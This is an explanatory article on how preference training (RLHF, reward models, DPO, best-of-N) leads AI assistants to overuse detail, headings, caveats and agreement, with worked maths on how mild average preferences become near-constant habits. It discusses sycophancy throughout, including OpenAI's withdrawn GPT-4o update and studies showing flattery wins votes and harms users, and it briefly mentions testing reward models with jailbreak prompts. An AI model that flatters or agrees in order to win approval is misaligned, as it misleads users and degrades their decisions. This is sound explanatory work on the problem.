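# Why AI assistants overuse detail, caveats, headings and agreement, and how this can be corrected

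## What is an over-generalised trait, and how are assistants trained on preferences?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that produce text one fragment at a time. Their developers have trained them further to answer requests in conversation, and much of that training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. This training has made the assistants much easier to use than the raw models, but it is also the main suspected cause of overlong answers, unnecessary headings and caveats, and praise for the person asking.

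Suppose someone asks in what year the Berlin Wall fell. One possible answer is:

> The Berlin Wall fell in 1989.

Another is:

> Great question! The fall of the Berlin Wall is one of the defining events of the twentieth century.
>
> **Background**
>
> East Germany began building the Wall in August 1961, and it divided the city for 28 years.
>
> **When it fell**
>
> The border crossings opened on the night of 9 November 1989.
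>
> **Points to keep in mind**
>
> "Fell" can mean different things. Much of the Wall was still standing in 1990, and German reunification came only in October of that year. You may wish to consult a specialist source for a fuller picture.

Both answers are correct, but the person asked for a year, and in the second answer they have to look halfway down the page to find it. A student starting an essay on the end of the Cold War might well want the second answer.

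An over-generalised trait is a feature of style or manner that is useful in answering some requests, but that an assistant also produces where it isn't useful. The second answer has four candidates: background detail, headings, caveats and praise. One bloated answer isn't enough to establish a trait, because the feature must keep appearing across requests where it isn't useful. A feature that is never useful is a defect rather than an over-generalised trait.

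Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of this kind on purpose. They set a plain answer beside a rewrite that exaggerates a single feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For a sample question about the health benefits of regular exercise, the flattering rewrite opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Each rewrite is meant to change only one feature, so that researchers can learn something about that feature from which version is preferred.

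### Disliked, liked on average, and right for this request

People tend to like many of the features that assistants overuse, such as headings and caveats, and training largely reflects that preference. Nathan Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook on preference training, writes that average users often like longer, complete answers better than terse ones, partly because length can look like thoroughness to someone reading quickly. He adds that not every user prefers this, and that developers train models to match the average of many people's judgements.

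An average like that can be accurate and still be a poor guide to answering the question about the Berlin Wall. If headings improve the answers to six requests out of ten and spoil the other four, people prefer headings on average, but headings are still wrong for those four. An assistant that could tell the two groups apart would use headings only for the six, while one that has learned only the average has no reason to leave them out of the other four. Averaging also hides differences between people, such as a reader who always wants one line and another who always wants five paragraphs.

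People dislike some features whatever the request, such as an answer in the wrong language. Responses with those features lose most of their comparisons, so training on the comparisons makes those features less common. Over-generalised traits are harder to remove because responses with them often win.

### From sample answers to comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the sequence of training steps that textbooks still teach. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next fragment of text on web pages. Predicting text is a different goal from doing what a user asks, so they first trained GPT-3 to reproduce sample answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts (the text of requests). Researchers call this step supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning.

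Today other models often write the samples. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course describes synthetic data as the dominant approach. A new assistant can therefore copy an older assistant's headings and hedges before anyone has compared two answers. The model from this step gives each possible answer to a request some probability. That distribution of answers is the base policy, the starting point for later training.

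The next step is to collect comparisons between answers. Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that this is done because people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Each record in the preference data contains a prompt, two answers, and a label for the one that won. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

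Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers, who had not written the prompts, could guess wrongly what the user meant. This mistake seems especially easy to make about style. A labeler who reads the Berlin question can't know whether the person was filling in a crossword or beginning an essay.

The label is also relative, because the labeler only chooses among the answers shown, and the winner may not be good or even correct. If both answers have headings, the label gives no information about whether the labeler prefers headings. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the preferences that can be measured from a dataset, which depend on how the two answers differ, from those the labelers actually expressed.

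A comparison records which answer won but not why. Suppose a labeler picks the long Berlin answer because it gives the exact day. The label applies to the whole answer, so the compliment, the headings and the advice to consult a specialist get credit along with the date. If short answers with the exact day also win other comparisons, more of the credit goes to the date. But when two features nearly always appear together, the data can't show which one labelers preferred.

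Some labeling tools also collect information such as written notes or an eight-point rating of how strongly the labeler prefers one response, though the rating doesn't record why. Lambert reports that developers still reduced this rating to a binary signal for training. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception because its training formula included a term for the strength of the preference, but Meta dropped the term for Llama 3.

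### The reward model

People can't compare every answer the assistant produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it takes in a request and an answer and returns one number, the score.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

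P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a labeler will choose A. If A leads by one point, the probability is about 73%, by two points about 88%, and by three points about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding five points to every answer doesn't change the probabilities. The difference in score is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will choose A.

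Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual winner. If the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, the loss is about 0.13 and the model changes little. If it scores the winner two points below the loser, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

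Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". It assumes that one number per answer can account for people's choices, which is a strong assumption when labelers disagree. The score depends on the request as well as the answer, so a reward model need not apply a blanket rule such as "headings are worth half a point". It could in principle give headings a high score in a tutorial and a low one in reply to a question about a date. Whether it learns to do so depends on the data and the training. Checking this in the finished model is not simple, because reward models can predict a judge's choice but, as Movva and colleagues put it, "do not yield insight as to why".

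### Training the assistant on the score

Once a developer has a reward model, they can improve the assistant without asking a labeler about each new answer. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

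Left to itself, this process would chase the score into strange territory. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores mean less the further the assistant moves from them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. Training looks for the assistant that maximises

average score − (1/k) × KL(trained assistant ‖ base policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained assistant has moved from the base policy. For each answer the trained assistant gives, we divide the answer's probability now by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero if the assistant has not changed.

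The number k is the optimisation pressure. With k at 2, an answer that has become ten times as probable as before costs about 1.15 points of score; with k at 10 it costs only 0.23, so training can go much further after a high score. (Notation varies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write β for the weight on the penalty, whereas Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for its inverse, which is k.)

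Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the assistant near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. However, it does not specifically protect against headings or flattery, because it penalises a move towards more compliments as much as an equally large move towards more accurate answers.

In the ideal case the objective has an exact solution. For each request, the trained assistant's probability of giving answer y is proportional to

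(base policy's probability of y) × exp(k × score of y)

Preference optimisation reweights the answers a model could already produce. It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on the answer's score, which is how a mild preference can grow into a near-constant habit.

A developer can also use the reward model without changing the assistant. In best-of-N, the base policy draws N answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. N has the same role here as k, since Shapira and colleagues point out that a larger N moves the selection further into the extreme high end of the scores. If the reward model overrates long answers, best-of-N will tend to pick long answers, even without any training. Developers can also keep the highest-scoring answers and train the assistant to imitate them, which is called rejection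 sampling.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above also works in reverse. If an assistant is the best possible one for some set of scores, then its own probabilities reveal those scores:

score of y = (1/k) × log(assistant's probability of y / base policy's probability of y) + a term that depends only on the request

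The last term is very hard to calculate, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request. The developer can then compute the loss directly from the comparisons. Each training step makes the winning answer more probable and the losing one less probable, and the change is larger when the assistant's implied scores rank the pair incorrectly. The developer doesn't need reinforcement learning or new answers from the assistant during training.

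Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also learns from preferences that come without reasons, so it raises the probability of the whole winning answer, including any opening compliment. DPO has no separate reward model, but a developer can use the scores it implies to test whether headings inflate an answer's score.

Lambert illustrates this kind of change with two answers from Tülu 3, an open family of models. Asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, the version trained with instruction tuning alone wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version also trained with DPO gave similar information at greater length, with numbered points and bold headings. Many readers may welcome that structure for an open question like this one. Whether the change in style is excessive depends on how the same model answers the Berlin question.

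### Where thumbs-up ratings and automated judges come in

Judgements come from users as well as paid labelers. Chat applications sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, and many put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. These buttons rate a single answer instead of comparing two, but the ratings can still be used in training as a separate reward signal.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several such signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI added thumbs data as a signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter its users. OpenAI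 also uses thumbs ratings after training, when it tests a candidate model on a small share of users before release and looks at their ratings, their side-by-side choices and how much they use the model.

The person who presses the button also asked the question, so they don't have to guess what the request was for, as a labeler does. But this also means that the person an answer flatters is the one who rates it. Lambert lists whether the same person should write a prompt and judge the answers as an open research question, and gives sycophancy as the reason to separate the two roles.

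A language model can also act as an automated judge, which receives a request and two answers and picks the better one. A reward model is slightly different because it scores one answer at a time, but Bharadwaj and colleagues treat both as "preference models", since both stand in for human judgement. Developers use automated judges to label comparisons for training, which is cheaper than hiring people, and to rank finished assistants by how often their answers win. According to Lambert, the balance between human and machine labels used to train the latest assistants is not public.

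Using the same judge to label training data and to measure progress can hide the judge's mistakes. If the judge favours answers with headings and bullet points, an assistant trained on its labels will tend to produce more such answers. Its win rate with that judge then goes up, but the developer can't tell from the win rate whether the answers are better or just have more bullet points.

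## When do people want detail, structure, caveats and agreement, and when do they not?

Developers train assistants on people's comparisons of answers, so the assistants' habits depend partly on which answers people prefer. In most of the large datasets, people favour direct answers and structured formatting. The results for length conflict. People slightly favour flattery, and their reaction to a caveat depends on the topic and on whether the response still answers the question.

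### Length

In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, people tended to rate longer answers higher. Its 1,396 participants wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four models to each opening prompt, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers, comparing answers to the same prompt and allowing for which model had written each one. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer (roughly, a typical difference in length) scored 5.56 points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in lists and headings added 1.93 points, while the same increase in refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers subtracted 2.14.

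However, the median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, while the padded answer about the Berlin Wall has about 90. PRISM therefore shows that people preferred a full paragraph to a line or two, but it can't show whether they prefer 600 words to 300.

HUMAINE, a newer and larger project run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, suggests the opposite about length. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about a subject they choose. They compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, then pick an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and US, and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, up to June 2026. A language model scored the conversations for features such as verbosity. The model that was more verbose in its conversation was slightly less likely to win.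 Each standard deviation of extra verbosity was associated with 4% lower odds of winning, after Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength.

In their comments, participants complained of "walls of text" and "a thesis every time" from some models, but often chose those models anyway because the content was richer. Prolific concludes that people reward information rather than word count.

Both results can be right. Going from 40 words to 80 may add a reason or example that the answer lacked, whereas going from 400 to 800 is more likely to add padding. The studies also measured different things, since Chen and colleagues counted words in single answers and Prolific had a model judge whole conversations. In HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, chosen answers were barely longer than rejected ones, averaging about 956 characters compared with 940, according to *Preference learning in shades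 of gray* (2026).

### Headings, hedges and jokes

Researchers may not think of every feature that matters, so Movva and colleagues built a method that finds the features first and names them afterwards. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 components, using about four for each pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a component is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the component if the results don't match the component's values. A regression then estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length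 held constant.

The analysis covered seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting did well across datasets. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values and advice, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

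These figures are averages over requests, because the regression gives each feature a single weight for the whole dataset. They don't show whether headings improve a travel itinerary but make a one-line answer worse. Movva and colleagues also warn that the features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to mark sustainability down even when someone asks about it.

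Hedging shows how much the details matter:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give a view on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |

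People penalise responses that hedge instead of answering. On abortion or religion, which PRISM's participants often discussed, they also penalise too much certainty. Adding a caveat to a real answer seems to matter much less, since Chen and colleagues found that cautionary phrases changed PRISM ratings by only 0.05 points. In HUMAINE, however, answers whose confidence better matched the evidence were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91), so even a warranted caveat can lose an assistant votes.

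Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly prefer an informal tone, which PRISM's participants dislike. Reddit users prefer answers that take a critical stance and dwell on harms, while Community Alignment's annotators dislike them. Developers often mix datasets like these in training, and Movva and colleagues point out that contradictory votes may cancel out or change the assistant's behavior in unexpected ways.

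Datasets also differ in which preferences they can be used to measure. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that 60% of answer pairs from public voting arenas differed in their use of bold and italics, compared with 2% in PRISM. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about whether people like bold text.

### Agreement

Prolific also checked whether sycophantic answers win more often. Across the votes on all 51 models, each standard deviation of extra sycophancy multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33, which means a 57% chance in an otherwise even contest. But models that win for reasons unrelated to flattery may also flatter more or less than others. After Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, or a chance of about 53%.

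The gap matters for training because reward models score responses on a log-odds scale. On that scale, the reward for sycophancy estimated from the pooled votes is about two and a half times as large as the estimate that adjusts for model strength. A reward model trained on the pooled votes without that adjustment could learn the inflated reward.

Pooling can inflate the apparent reward for sycophancy only if the models with higher sycophancy scores tend to be stronger. Prolific instead attributes the inflation to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but these would lose often and make sycophancy look less rewarding than it is. Prolific also says that the models that rely on flattery are already near the bottom of its ranking, which is hard to reconcile with the more sycophantic models being stronger. The smaller figure of 1.12 doesn't depend on what caused the inflation, but it does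 depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as sycophantic.

Sycophancy was also almost unrelated to whether the answer achieved the user's goal (a correlation of 0.04), and controlling for goal achievement didn't shrink sycophancy's effect on people's preferences. So people slightly preferred sycophantic answers whether or not those answers achieved the goal. Achieving the goal had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of 1.28.

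Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, as when someone writes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted the claims that users make in three datasets. HH-RLHF has a larger share of valid claims, mostly about facts, while Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) has more invalid ones. Community Alignment has relatively more claims about morality, relationships and the users themselves. People who preferred the more agreeable answer in HH-RLHF may therefore often have been choosing the accurate one, which is less likely in Chatbot Arena.

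### The request and the person

What people want depends on the task. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which examines real conversations from the WildChat collection, describes users who want step-by-step reasoning in maths and a quick takeaway in everyday advice. In HUMAINE, votes decided by an answer's sources were concentrated in coding and technical questions. Chen and colleagues found that extra length earned more points when the prompt was long and when the topic was controversial. Refusals lost fewer points on controversial topics.

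Expertise may matter too. A pharmacist checking a maximum dose needs the number, while someone taking the medicine for the first time may also need the warning that goes with it. If both type the same question, the assistant can't tell them apart.

People also differ in taste. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each annotator in Community Alignment and found that annotators disagreed far more about paragraphs versus bullet points than about any other feature. On average they clearly prefer bullet points, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. People also disagree about length. In Chen and colleagues' model, the average weight on length is 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven marks longer answers down.

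Learning each user's taste may not be enough, because for most features in PRISM, the weights varied at least as much between conversations as between people. A user who usually likes long answers may still want only the year when asking when something happened. Chen and colleagues also couldn't estimate individual weights reliably, because the median person had only six conversations. Their basic model, which treated everyone alike, put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the most useful personal information, what people had written in feedback on their other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still treated everyone alike raised it by 1.11.

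Prolific ran into a similar limit in HUMAINE. It tried to predict each person's choice from the two conversations, using length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores from a language model, and got about 66% right. It then asked a language model to read both conversations and name the winner, and also gave that model the person's past reasoning, but accuracy changed by only about a point. Another language model studied the votes and proposed new features, such as whether an answer commits to a recommendation. Its explanations sounded convincing only because it knew who had won. When Prolific scored the features without knowing the winners, its predictions became 1.4 points worse.

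Prolific thinks the 66% rate of correct guesses may be a natural ceiling. In a separate analysis, a single general sense of which model was better accounted for 65% of the variation in people's five ratings, and Prolific thinks the match is "probably not a coincidence". This is weak evidence, because 65% is a share of variance, while 66% is a rate of correct guesses, for which chance gives 50%.

The remaining third of choices could be noise, or could reflect something the features miss, such as whether the answer fitted the person's circumstances. Prolific would have to show the same people the same comparisons twice to find out, and it hasn't yet done so. Either way, a reward model can learn only the part of people's choices that it can predict from the text.

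### What OpenAI asks of its assistants

Some developers write down what they consider a fitting answer rather than treating votes as the final word. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that context can override. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level. For example, a user can lift the default against swearing just by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. By the same logic, if a question plainly needs only one line, the model should leave out headings even if the user never mentions them.

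A user who asks for code may want a detailed explanation or just code that runs, and it's often unclear from the request which. OpenAI uses this example to explain why it sets defaults. OpenAI considers it impractical for a model to work out what the user wants from general principles each time, and says that doing so would make the model less predictable. It accepts that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

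OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives clarity and usability as the goal of formatting, whether the answer is a bulleted list, a code snippet or a spoken conversation. The medium matters because a heading that helps someone scan a screen is useless when read aloud. The Decoder, a news site, quotes an early 2025 edition of the Model Spec in which OpenAI discourages flattery, asking the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

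The document's 2025 edition lists expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new edition clarifies what an assistant should do when a request rests on a false or unsupported premise, and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes concern cases where an assistant should disagree or qualify its answer.

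A user who writes "one paragraph" or "no lists" has said what format they want. Under the 2025 edition, the assistant must follow such an instruction unless it conflicts with a more authoritative one or a later message replaces it. The assistant should also tend to treat earlier context as still relevant, so "no lists" should normally still apply five messages later.

OpenAI acknowledged in the same edition that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests of how closely models follow it. Whether a model obeys a format instruction is one of the easier things to test, since a program can count paragraphs or look for bullet points. But an assistant could pass every such test and still overuse lists, by leaving them out whenever a user forbids them and using them the rest of the time.

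### Do votes show what people want?

Some researchers doubt that ratings express settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings are "non-attitudes", scores that people give without having a view, and that others are made up on the spot from whatever stands out, such as tone in one case and detail in another. In one example, an answer that merely echoed the prompt received a score of 1, which fits the failure, but also a 47, which suggests that the person didn't read the answer. If people sometimes rate answers without reading them, features that are visible at a glance have an advantage.

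*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), the academic paper on HUMAINE, makes a related criticism of earlier preference rankings. It argues that their anonymous volunteers don't represent the public, that many judgements follow only a brief exchange, and that a single vote doesn't show which of several possible reasons led to it.

Even attentive people can miss a response's later effects if they vote as soon as the conversation ends. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. After a single interaction with a sycophantic assistant, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others.

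Prolific argues that voters have better taste than critics assume. It counted the contests in which the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and those in which a less effective answer won while being wordier or more flattering. The first kind outnumbered the second by 2.49 to 1. That is encouraging, but a language model judged which answers were effective. Prolific's other figures also imply that the two kinds together make up only about a quarter of contests, so the ratio doesn't explain most votes.

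People's descriptions of their own preferences better support the defenders. In PRISM, participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, so their votes on length reflected a preference that they could state and that lasted beyond one conversation. Movva and colleagues compared annotators' written explanations with the features their method had found in the same pairs of responses. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of those features, compared with 33% when the features were chosen at random from those absent from the pair.

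The form of an answer may affect the qualities people see in it. Participants in PRISM rated longer answers as more factual and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. The density of numbers and names in an answer made almost no difference to how factual it seemed. A longer answer with the same density contains more facts in total, so the participants may have been right. They may also have taken length as a sign of care. Chen and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations because nobody independently checked the answers' accuracy.

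Votes are probably most trustworthy when one answer is clearly better. In HUMAINE, Prolific found that its predictions were good in those cases and poor when the two answers were close. Close contests may also be getting more common. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface features has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, which it attributes to models becoming more alike in substance. Even so, its ranking of models barely changes when corrected for sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. But a ranking only compares models with one another, so it wouldn't change if they all became more flattering together.

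## How does a mild average preference become a near-constant habit?

When people vote on headings, length or agreement, a large minority usually favors the losing side. Training on those votes can still produce an assistant that uses the winning feature almost every time. The Bradley–Terry model and the formula for the ideal trained assistant are enough to show how this happens.

### A worked example

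Suppose 80% of the requests an assistant receives are how-to questions, for which 70% of raters prefer an answer with headings. The other 20% are quick questions, such as the one about the Berlin Wall, for which only 30% of raters prefer headings. The raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they have headings. Across all comparisons, headings win 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time.

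Suppose the reward model can detect only whether an answer has headings, so it can't distinguish a how-to question from a quick one. It then learns only how many points headings are worth. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference in score is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so headings are worth ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 points.

Suppose the base policy uses headings in half of its answers, both to quick questions and to how-to questions, so the odds of headings are 1 to 1. Preference optimisation multiplies those odds by exp(k × 0.49), where k is the optimisation pressure. If k is 5, the odds become about 11.6 to 1, and the trained assistant uses headings in 92% of its answers to each kind of question.

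Best-of-8 sampling makes headings even more common. The base policy generates eight answers, and all eight lack headings in only 1 of every 256 requests. In the other 255, the reward model scores an answer with headings highest, so the user sees headings 99.6% of the time.

A better reward model could learn a separate value for each kind of question. Headings would then be worth ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, in how-to answers and −0.85 points in quick ones. With k at 5, the assistant would use headings in 98.6% of how-to answers and 1.4% of quick ones.

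| Optimisation pressure (k) | One score for all questions | Separate scores: how-to questions | Separate scores: quick questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 73% | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The table shows two separate faults, pooling and sharpening. Pooling means learning a single preference from requests that call for different things, and it is why the quick questions get headings at all. Sharpening turns a majority preference into a near-certainty, even when the reward model scores answers to each kind of question correctly. In the how-to case, 30% of raters dislike headings, but they get an answer without headings only 1.4% of the time.

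Training on the single pooled score with k at 5 reduces the share of quick questions answered in the form that the rater prefers from 50% to 33%. A developer who looks only at averages could mistake the result for progress, because the gain on how-to questions raises the overall share from 50% to 60%.

### Pooling and hidden context

Real reward models also take the request as input, but this helps only if the text reveals what the person wants. The question about the Berlin Wall doesn't reveal whether the person is doing a crossword or starting an essay, so a reward model has to score each answer the same way in both cases.

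*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but doesn't reach the reward model. This includes who the rater is, what they need, what instructions they are following and whether they are paying attention.

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another possible answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

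The Borda count depends on how often people prefer an answer, not on how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the others, this information may determine whether they can afford to go.

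Suppose 80% of the students are from richer families. The paragraph about the grant annoys each of them, a loss of one unit, but gives each of the other 20% a benefit of 100 units. The average net benefit is then 19.2 units per student. But the paragraph loses 80% of comparisons, so its score is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If the base policy includes the paragraph half the time, training with k = 5 reduces that to about one answer in a thousand.

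More data wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't in general show which answer has the highest average benefit. They also prove that if hidden context scatters people's opinions of every answer in the same way, like random error, the scores usually still put the answers in the right order. The order can be wrong when hidden context matters much more for some answers than for others, as it does with the grant.

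Their experiment used HH-RLHF, the older Anthropic dataset. Labelers chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. When a developer combines the halves, the reward model gets no information about which instruction produced a given label. The team trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

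| Training data | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher | Correct choices on ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model did worse on each test than the model trained for that test. It had learned a compromise between two goals, much as the single score for headings is a compromise between two kinds of question.

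Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a way to detect hidden context. Their modified reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one score, and the range is wide where the labels conflict. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that the data mixes different standards, although it wouldn't show what they are.

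### Why training sharpens a preference

The top row of the table is a special case. When k is 1 and the base policy uses headings half the time, the assistant uses headings exactly as often as raters choose them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that usage matches preference in general only if k is 1 and the base policy gives every answer the same probability. No real language model meets the second condition.

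Without a KL penalty, an assistant that maximises its score gives the same answer every time even if only 51% of people prefer it, because that answer scores slightly higher. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice disappears, "preference collapse". They stress that even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it, because the distortion comes from what training maximises.

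The KL penalty limits sharpening, but it also carries over the base policy's habits. In the worked example, if the base policy used headings in 5% of answers instead of 50%, training with k at 5 would raise the figure to 38%. If it already used them in 90% of answers, perhaps because it had learned from an older assistant's samples, the same training would raise the figure to 99%.

Real base policies can be very uneven. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and found that one answer was usually vastly more probable than the other. A reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They suspect that length partly explains the gap in probability, since each added word makes a text less probable.

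They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in theory makes usage match preference. On a small model, this produced text so improbable that much of it was likely meaningless, so they had to restore the pull towards the base policy for answers the base policy would rarely give. With that change, the mismatch between usage and preference fell by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on the smaller model.

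It isn't obvious that developers should want usage to match preference in matters of style. On the how-to questions, 70% of raters get the form they prefer if the assistant always uses headings, but only 58% do if it uses them 70% of the time at random (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An assistant that can't tell who is asking therefore pleases more people by always using the form the majority prefers, although the same minority then never gets the form it prefers. Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with opinions and decisions, where the user may need to know the proportions themselves.

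Sharpening harms style most when it amplifies a preference that is wrong for the request. Pooling alone would put headings in 62% of the quick answers, and sharpening raises this to 92%.

### Which behaviours grow?

In the example, the reward model detects nothing except headings. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and Shapira and colleagues worked out in general when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. For any behaviour and any request, the ideal trained assistant satisfies

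change in frequency = covariance(behaviour, exp(k × score)) / average of exp(k × score)

The covariance and the average are both over the base policy's answers to that request. If answers with the behaviour tend to have higher values of exp(k × score) than answers without it, the covariance is positive and the behaviour becomes more common. A negative covariance makes it rarer.

Under this formula, a behaviour can become more common even if raters don't like the behaviour itself. Suppose the reward model gives one point for the exact day the Wall fell and ignores headings. If 60% of the base policy's answers with headings give the day, compared with 40% of those without, then training for the day also makes headings more common. But with k at 5, headings rise only from 50% to about 60%, and they level off there because nearly every chosen answer already gives the day. If headings earned points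 themselves, they would keep spreading as k increased.

When a behaviour is either present or absent, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that have the behaviour. Let m₁ be the average of exp(k × score) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

If we set the score without headings at zero, with k at 5 and p at 0.5, then m₁ is about 11.6 and m₀ is 1. The share of responses with headings rises by 0.25 × 10.6 / 6.3, or 0.42, from 50% to 92% as before.

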